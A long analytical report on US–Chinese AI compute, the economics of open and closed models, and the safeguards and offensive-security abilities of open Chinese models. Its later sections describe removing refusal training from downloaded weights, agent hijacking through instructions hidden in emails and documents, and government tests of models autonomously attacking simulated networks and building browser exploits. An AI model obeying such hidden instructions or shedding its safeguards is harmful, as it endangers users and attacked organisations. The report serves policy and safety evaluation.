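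Training on Chinese chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese developers can already train large models without Nvidia. But 50,000 chips like the 910C would have only about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

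### Whether the gap will grow or shrink

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two US policies. If Washington strictly enforces controls on chip smuggling and renting and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, the US lead in compute rises from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 it is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through US cloud providers, the lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to fivefold or threefold by 2030.

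The table below shows these ratios in months, using the invented growth rates from earlier. The last column assumes that distillation lets the follower manage with a third of the compute.

| US lead in compute | Lag with up-to-date methods | Lag with distillation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months | none |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 2 months |
| 7-fold | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
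| 12-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 17-fold | 14 months | 8 months |

In practice, a follower can't eliminate its lag this way, because it has to wait for a teacher model to copy. The table also treats each country's compute as if one developer controlled it. But on these assumptions, doubling the gap in compute adds only about three months to the lag, while ending distillation adds about five. US developers may therefore gain more by keeping Chinese companies away from their models' outputs than the government gains by restricting chips, although companies can easily replace banned accounts.

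People who expect the gap to grow point to the US building boom, and to Huawei's shortage of memory and modern manufacturing. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. A lead in compute could also matter more once AI does much of the research, because more chips would then mean more AI researchers. And if the leading developers keep their best models to themselves, followers will have only weaker ones to distill.

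The argument that the gap in computing power could close rests on export policy and Chinese chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes looser controls, calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues against tight controls, saying they push China to become self-reliant sooner. Rhodium Group's strict scenario partly supports his argument, since a fast expansion of Chinese production would undo the effect of enforcement by 2030.

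The compute gap seems more likely to grow until about 2028. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then, and Ho thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. But the US may not keep to a strict policy. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between its two scenarios is most likely, partly because US officials worry about how China would retaliate.

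## Whether buyers pay more for the best model

In 2025 most buyers paid more for closed models, even when open ones did nearly as well on tests. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined daily records from the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. A million tokens cost an average of $1.86 from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one, 87% less, although open models scored about 90% as high on a difficult science test.

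In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, brought in $76,000. Nagle and Yue also compared models with similar prices and test scores, and found that open ones got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones.

### The estimate of $24.8 billion in lost savings

Nagle and Yue calculated what buyers could have saved by switching:

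1. For each closed model and each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. If there was one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it and worked out the saving.
3. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing between suitable open models. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of what buyers had spent, with a median of 70.6%.
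4. They applied the 70.6% to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for 2025, which gives $24.8 billion.

Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. A company that sent GPT-4.1 a billion input tokens a month could have cut its bill for them from $2,000 to $180 by switching to Qwen.

The estimate assumes that benchmarks measure everything buyers care about, that both models need the same number of tokens for a task, and that OpenRouter's customers are typical. It also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle says in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, so moving away from it is expensive at first.

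The market may also have been smaller than Nagle and Yue thought. They started from a mid-2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures and assumed exponential growth for the rest of the year. At the end of the year, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that companies had spent $37 billion on generative AI, including $19 billion on finished applications. That left at most $18 billion for everything else, including direct purchases of model access. The same 70.6% saving would then be no more than $12.7 billion, although application prices may include some spending on models.

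Buyers could have got some of the savings without open models by moving to newer, cheaper closed ones. If open models had disappeared, their users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more for closed models that were at least as good.

Nagle and Yue list many reasons buyers might stay with closed models, but their data can't show which ones explain buyers' choices. Closed models may be more reliable in ways that tests miss, or buyers may want an established company to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some buyers haven't noticed the alternatives, or wrongly think that using an open model makes their data public. The last two reasons should weaken as buyers learn more, while a reliability advantage could last as long as closed developers stay ahead.

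### Why price seemed to matter so little

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use. They work for OpenRouter and for a16z, one of its investors. When they compared models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They concluded that closed developers could still charge high prices for important work.

Price elasticity is how strongly demand responds to price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% price cut raises use by about 1%, if nothing else changes. But comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of price, because expensive models are usually better.

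Suppose the true price elasticity is 1, and one model costs $2 per million tokens and another $0.20. If they were equally good, the cheaper one would get ten times as much use. But if the expensive one's quality makes it nine times as popular at any given price, the cheaper one gets only 1.1 times as much. Someone who compared only the two models' prices and use would conclude that a 10% price cut raises use by 0.5%, when it would raise it by about 11%.

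In general, if use depends on price P and quality S as

log(use) = a − ε log P + γS,

and S rises by δ for each unit of log P, the slope of the chart is −ε + γδ. The benefit of higher quality can therefore hide nearly all of the effect of price.

Developers don't behave as if demand were this insensitive to price. With an elasticity of 0.06, a developer that doubled its price would lose only 4% of its usage and earn 92% more revenue. Yet OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% when Google offered a similar model for less.

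Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came closer to holding quality constant by comparing the same open model at different hosts. A 10% lower price went with about 12% more use (an elasticity of 1.11), compared with about 6% when they ignored which model each host was selling.

This estimate has its own problems. OpenRouter's software considers price when it chooses a host for customers who haven't named one, so part of the response to price comes from software and not from buyers. Hosts of the same model can also differ in answer quality, according to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026).

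Even so, an elasticity of about 1 is surprisingly low for sellers of the same weights. If buyers saw the hosts as interchangeable, a slightly cheaper host would win nearly all the customers. Demirer and colleagues also think a general fall in prices would raise total use by much less than their estimate implies, at least in the short run.

Neither study measures how many customers a closed developer would lose if it raised its price while its rivals kept theirs the same. Measuring this would require data on price changes unrelated to the model's quality or to demand for it.

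### What buyers do with falling prices

Most buyers don't use the best model. Demirer and colleagues rated models from 0 to 1 on an index of test scores. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less.

Demand for quality also depended on the task. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Buyers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search-engine rankings, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. They may have chosen cheap models for legal work, despite its importance, because many legal requests are simple.

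As models became cheaper, buyers moved to better ones at about the same price per token. The average price they paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44. This supports the view that developers can keep making money from a lead in quality, although most buyers still used models some distance behind the frontier.

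Buyers also tended to stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the model drew its users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on rivals. In the survey behind Menlo's mid-2025 estimate, only 11% of teams had changed vendor in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

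Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in its first month were still using it five months later. People who started later stopped using it sooner. The researchers think users stay with the first model that solves a difficult problem for them because they build their systems around it.

Customers weren't loyal enough to keep any developer in first place for long. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace during the year. xAI gained its share with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programming. Demirer and colleagues partly attribute the fall in open models' share of tokens, from 45% in August to 25% in December, to that model. Developers of closed models can therefore win back customers with cheaper models as well as better ones.

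### The change on OpenRouter in 2026

In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer receiving the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks.

Chinese models still led on OpenRouter in November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reported that six of the nine most-used models in the week ending on the 22nd were Chinese, and that they processed 111 of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone accounted for more than 80 trillion. OpenRouter processed only just over 100 trillion tokens in almost all of 2025.

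The ranking by spending is different. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* ("China's large language models extend their lead in API use"), reports that writing software was the largest category, with 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, so the leading closed model earned about twice as much as the leading open one. This was still a large gain for open models, which together took only 4% of OpenRouter's revenue in 2025.

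Some companies have moved much of their work to open models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for AI than for its staff. In June 2026 it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model and cut its inference costs by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower answers. 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), a Chinese report on how US companies use these models, also describes Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half while its token use kept growing.

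Coinbase moved routine work such as reviewing code and summarising documents, which people who see models as a commodity expect buyers to switch first. Lindy's experience threatens closed developers more, because AI is Lindy's main product. However, companies that save a lot by switching are more likely to talk about it than companies that tried switching and went back.

#### What OpenRouter leaves out

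OpenRouter doesn't record direct purchases from developers, subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT, or the use of models that companies run on their own machines. Microsoft's Azure service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter did in the whole year.

OpenRouter's customers, mostly app developers and start-ups, are also unusually free to switch models. Nagle and Yue reasoned that if even these customers underused open models in 2025, other companies probably underused them more. For the same reason, the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter in 2026 probably overstates how far other companies have switched to them.

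Token counts also favour cheap models, because people use them for work they wouldn't pay much for. In 2025, more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter was role-play and storytelling. By autumn 2026, agents generated 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) ("Chinese AI gets 89% of what US companies pay for open models").

### What large companies spend

Menlo's 2026 survey gives a better view of larger buyers. In September, the polling company Morning Consult asked 400 US business decision-makers about their AI spending, which totaled more than $4 billion. The table combines the figures that 观察者网 and 凤凰网科技 report from Menlo's study.

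| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 19% | 81% |
| Tokens compared with a year earlier | 22.5 times | 12.1 times |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Share of spending on models | 4% | 96% |

These figures are consistent. If open models process 19% of tokens at $0.13 per million and the other 81% cost $0.70 per million, open models receive about 4% of the money. Their share of companies' tokens had risen from 11% a year earlier, but companies still used open models far less than OpenRouter's customers did.

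Open models gained on closed ones in use, but their share of spending probably didn't grow. Their use rose 22.5-fold while their average price fell by more than two-thirds, so spending on them rose about sevenfold. Spending on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also rose about sevenfold, from roughly $16.5 billion to $122.7 billion.

Menlo's figures also suggest that buyers pay more for better open models. Kimi received 61% of US companies' spending on open models, compared with 15% for DeepSeek and 11% for Zhipu's GLM. But DeepSeek processes far more tokens than Kimi on OpenRouter. Companies apparently spend most of their open-model budget on Kimi, the strongest and most expensive of the three, and use DeepSeek for large amounts of cheap work.

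Chinese models accounted for 89% of this spending, but the money didn't necessarily go to their developers. A US company can pay a US host to run Kimi, and 凤凰网科技 argues that the model developers aren't making money from this boom. Some of the spending also goes on adapting models. About 10% of AI developers now train models further for their own purposes, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those developers rely on outside partners to do it.

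Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in how people see this market. Investors' surveys also disagree. In Menlo's mid-2025 study, Anthropic was the largest supplier to companies, with a 32% share. A survey by another investor, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%. The surveys took place at different times, and a16z's covered the chief information officers of large companies, while Menlo's included start-ups. The finding that open models get only a few per cent of spending is better supported, because Nagle and Yue found the same in actual sales.

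### Prices of cheap and expensive models

If only cheap models are becoming a commodity, their prices should fall faster than those of the best models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tested this with prices from 2020 to early 2026. For each group of models, Du fitted the curve

P(t) = P₀e^(−λt),

where P₀ is the starting price and λ is the rate of decline. The price halves every ln 2/λ years.

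| Group | Price per million input tokens | Time for the price to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid-tier | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | no clear trend | 3% |

These results fit the idea that competition affects cheap models most, but the evidence is weak. Du had only about 60 prices, 12 of them for flagships. Sorting models by price also hides price cuts. If a developer cuts the price of a flagship from $10 to $4, the model drops into the mid-tier group and the flagship group shows no decline. Du also sorts inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price to illustrate the fall in mid-tier prices.

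Flagship prices fell in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 below its predecessor.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of any group. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. Mozilla estimates that the price fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. The estimates differ partly because Demirer and colleagues counted only input prices, while Mozilla combined input and output prices. On either estimate, a developer can't charge a high price for the same ability for long.

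DeepSeek raised prices on 16 August 2026, against the trend. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model. DeepSeek had become the most-requested developer on OpenRouter 13 days earlier, and it was still well ahead in November, though with a newer model.

A shortage of computing power is a more likely cause than a lack of competition. Other hosts could have undercut DeepSeek, unless they also found the models expensive to run or customers preferred to buy from the developer.

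### Anthropic's results for the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing. But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. Anthropic still made an operating profit on the adjusted figures it had given investors, so whether it was profitable depends on which costs it counts.

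Either competition or higher computing costs can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a developer sells 100 units at $10 that cost $9 each to provide, for a profit of $100. If the cost per unit rises to $10.30, it loses $30 on revenue of $1,000. If competitors instead force its price down to $8.70, it also loses $30, but on revenue of $870. Because the loss is the same in both cases, we need to look at revenue and prices to tell them apart.

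Anthropic's loss looks more like a cost problem. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, and its revenue was still growing quickly. The lower price of Fable 5.2 can't have contributed, because that model came out after the quarter ended.

Competition may have contributed to the slower growth. The reported rates imply that Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Kimi K3 came out in July, and some customers may have switched to it or to OpenAI's cheaper models. But Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve more customers, or lost existing ones when it had to turn off its newest models in June. Total revenue isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

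Competition among closed developers can also raise their computing costs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all need advanced chips and data centres, and when they bid against each other, suppliers can charge more. This can shrink a closed developer's margins even if no customer leaves for an open model.

Developers of open models earn far less from the same market. By Menlo's figures, open models process about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, which at $0.13 per million tokens comes to about $1.1 billion a quarter. That is about a fifteenth of Anthropic's revenue, and the developers share it with hosting companies. But Chinese developers also spend far less on compute, so they have much less to recover.

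A price war would cost Anthropic more than the contracts it blamed for its loss. If it cut all its prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, it would lose $3.4 billion of revenue a quarter. If customers responded by using 25% more, revenue would stay the same, but processing the extra tokens would add about $2.1 billion a quarter to its costs, assuming that serving customers had taken half of its revenue.

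The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To pay for these commitments, the company needs to keep growing without having to cut prices much faster than its costs fall.

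## What safeguards open and Chinese models carry

A developer that sells access to a model can guard against misuse both during training and on the servers that run the model. If it publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer's only safeguards are those trained into the weights. How well those safeguards work depends partly on how much effort the developer put into them before release.

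### Which safeguards survive release

| Safeguard | What it does | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer looks for misuse in customers' requests | Each host decides whether to do this |
| Filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests or answers | Each host decides whether to use them |
| Bans and identity checks | The developer chooses who may use the model | Anyone with a copy can use it |
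| Repairs and withdrawal | The developer corrects the model or turns it off | Old copies keep working |
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Copies include it, but users can often remove it |
| Leaving out dangerous data | The model doesn't learn some dangerous skills | Copies lack the skills until someone teaches them |

If refusals stopped 80% of harmful requests and a filter stopped 90% of the rest, 2% would succeed on the developer's own servers. Someone who ran the weights without the filter would get 20% through, and someone who also removed the refusals would get 100% through. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

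Leaving dangerous data out of training works differently because it reduces what the model can do. To undo it, someone has to find the missing data and pay for more training. But many dangerous skills build on useful ones. Repairing a security flaw, for example, requires much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

The developer of an open model also can't check who is using a downloaded copy. A security team may want a working attack, or exploit, to prove that a flaw is serious, and a criminal may want the same exploit. The developer of a closed model can limit this help to registered security teams, but the developer of an open model has to choose one behaviour for everyone, so a model that refuses criminals also refuses security teams.

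Hosting companies can restore some control. Kimi K3 is so large that most users have to rent it, and a host can filter requests and ban customers. The Next Web reports that the French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It can help a company prevent misuse of its own service, but criminals won't install it.

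Hosts are a less important safeguard for smaller models, which more people can run themselves. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, and at one byte per weight it would fit in the memory of a single high-end desktop computer. Licences don't make up for this, because a criminal can ignore them.

### What the models refuse

Whether an open model refuses a request can depend mostly on how the user describes it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers gave Zhipu's model 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. It never refused during ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits, although each task could run to 300 messages. Criminals have little reason to state their purpose, so refusals of this kind probably stop few of them.

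In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only how willing the model was to answer and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct or useful to an attacker.

In tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

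These comparisons show what a user can get from each model, but they are weaker evidence of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and tested the US models with the filters that ordinary customers face. The filters may have stopped many of the blocked requests. Zhipu might also filter requests on its own service, which CAISI didn't test.

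GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. In another test, with attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open models but not as long as the US closed ones. Hijacking harms the customer who uses the model, so Zhipu has a commercial reason to prevent it. Customers have no reason to remove this protection from their copies, so it is more likely to remain in place after release than a refusal to help criminals.

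### How well open models can hack

Weak safeguards matter more when the model is good at hacking. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, while eight normally needed more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

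GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out a whole attack by themselves on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

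AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, even if it could do the next step.

The open models were much cheaper. The table uses the prices on each developer's own service. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

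| Open model | Closed model | Cost per task | Cost of a 100-million-token network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 | $46 against $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 | $1.19 against $85 |

One network attack with Opus costs as much as about 71 attempts with V4 Pro, but the extra attempts help an attacker only if V4 Pro has some chance of succeeding. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro rarely refused, and the few refusals did not prevent AISI from completing the tests.

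#### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They used ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an exploit, from crashing the browser to running the attacker's code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the newest leading US models scored significantly higher.

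K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. If every attempt had a one-in-ten chance, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would be riskier for the attacker, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it network access.

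K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the US models without their usual filters to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help with hacking from them than their scores suggest. For a criminal who can't get past those filters, K3 may therefore be more useful than a closed model with a much higher score.

The security company Irregular also ran K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 performed strongly on short technical tasks and was particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

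#### Other estimates of the lag

CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 was therefore relatively strong at hacking, which had been one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

In October, Epoch AI found a six- to seven-month lag for GLM-5.3. This doesn't show that the gap had grown since AISI's study, because the two organisations used different tests. Both estimates also came before Kimi K3.1 Pro. But closed models had improved unusually fast in April, and AISI had warned that its July result didn't show whether open models would make the same jump.

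### The lag as preparation time

While open models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. In the earlier example, 5% of the organisations that are still unprotected install a defence each week. About 11% would still be exposed when an equally capable open model appeared after ten months, compared with about 42% if it appeared after four. The shrinking gap that AISI measured could leave several times as many organisations exposed.

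Most defenders get less time than the full lag. Anthropic's ordinary customers got Fable 5 about two months after selected organisations got Mythos Preview, a similar model. These customers also had less help, because Fable's filters can block defensive work.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish repaired code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the repair to find the original flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working exploits for about $1,000 each that required only one click from the victim.

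GLM-5.3 could do this even though it was months behind the best closed models. The lag gives defenders time to prepare only for abilities that open models don't have yet. Defenders need to get fixes to users faster to protect them against abilities that open models already have. An organisation that takes months to install updates stays exposed however long the lag is.

In late October 2026, so many developers disclosed critical flaws that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess was that defenders were bringing in more people and resources, and he thought reports of overstretched emergency teams were a sign that the system was working. He may be right, since a disclosure often means that someone is repairing the flaw, but the Firefox experiment suggests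 that a wave of repairs also gives attackers a lot to work from.

### What the Chinese government asks for

Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI.

CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently train a model to avoid a subject when it has a strong reason to. K3 therefore probably builds exploits more because of Moonshot's priorities than because Moonshot lacks the skill to prevent it. However, political questions are easier to recognise than requests for exploits, and refusing them does not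 drive away programmers who need help with security.

The Chinese government's priorities may be changing. In mid-October 2026, it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft mentions attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. The proposal was still open for public comment later that month.

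The rules' effect on open models depends on how officials define an export. If publishing weights for foreigners to download counts as an export, the rules could keep some of the strongest Chinese models private. If the rules cover only specialised hacking products, they will change little, because general coding models such as K3 can already do much of the same hacking work. Washington's voluntary reviews of new models don't fill this gap either, because they reportedly left out open ones.

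### Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models, but it published none for its own model, GLM-5.2. CAISI also notes that Zhipu reported no test results of its own for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

Zhipu was more open about GLM-5.3. It wrote in the model's description, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it expanded the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on tests of exploit development. On 14 August, Zhipu said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

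A two-week delay gives defenders little time: in the example, with a four-month lag, it would lower the share of exposed organisations from about 42% to 38%. Selected security partners could also use the delay to test the model and make lasting repairs to their own software. But once the weights were released, any filters or account checks that Zhipu had used during the delay did not protect against misuse of downloaded copies.

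OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their best hacking models to registered organisations, but they can keep the restriction in place. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Zhipu's guardrails as temporary by comparison. Zhipu released the weights under a permissive licence. Any changes it made to the model during the delay did not prevent GLM-5.3 from building the Firefox exploits that Ament and colleagues reported in October.

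### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training continued. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier*, Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that including security tasks was at least a choice to teach it something close to hacking.

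Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program, and had three attempts to make the program run the model's code. The table combines Moonshot's results as reported by AsiaOne and by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

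| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 points higher than K3, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't check the figures. Still, developers rarely publish comparisons of the same model with and without a safeguard, and a company seeking only good publicity might have left out such a modest result.

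Most of the gain probably came from general training. Moonshot AI says it used reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work at once and saw improvement in all of them. A model that gets better at long programming tasks will also get better at building exploits, which is one such task. If so, a developer can't remove most of the hacking ability without making the model worse at coding, which is what many customers pay for.

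The removal doesn't seem to have hurt K3.1 Pro much as a product. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

#### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company claims that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

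Under this rule, an open developer could publish a model with any hacking ability, however dangerous, once some closed model had the same ability. If Moonshot instead promised never to publish a model that could reliably complete a particular simulated attack, it would eventually have to keep a model private or find a better way to remove the skill. The comparison with closed models also ignores their filters, which keep many customers from using the abilities Moonshot measures itself against.

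One developer's restraint also has a limited effect while others publish stronger models. On Moonshot's test, V4.1 Flash was better at hacking than the released K3.1 Pro, so a criminal could choose V4.1 Flash instead. If Moonshot had kept the security data, the best open score in the table would have been 90.5% rather than 85.7%, a difference of 4.8 points. That is about half of the reduction in K3.1 Pro's own score.

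### Open weights and developers' choices

Some of these risks are the same no matter who publishes the weights. Amazon can't monitor or recall downloaded copies of Ergo, and neither can Meta with Muse Spark Open or Moonshot with K3. A Chinese developer that sells a model only as a service, as Alibaba has done with some of its strongest models, can use the same filters and bans as Anthropic.

Differences between open models are better evidence of developers' choices. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 or the other Chinese models tested, but GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions and was harder to hijack. Even without controlling the servers a model runs on, developers can also choose whether to test it for dangerous abilities before release, whether to publish the results, and which skills to train.

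The tests so far don't separate the effect of filters well from differences between US and Chinese developers, because the US models CAISI used as a reference for refusals were closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing Ergo, Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro on the same requests, all from downloaded weights, would show whether Chinese developers train their models to refuse less than US developers do.

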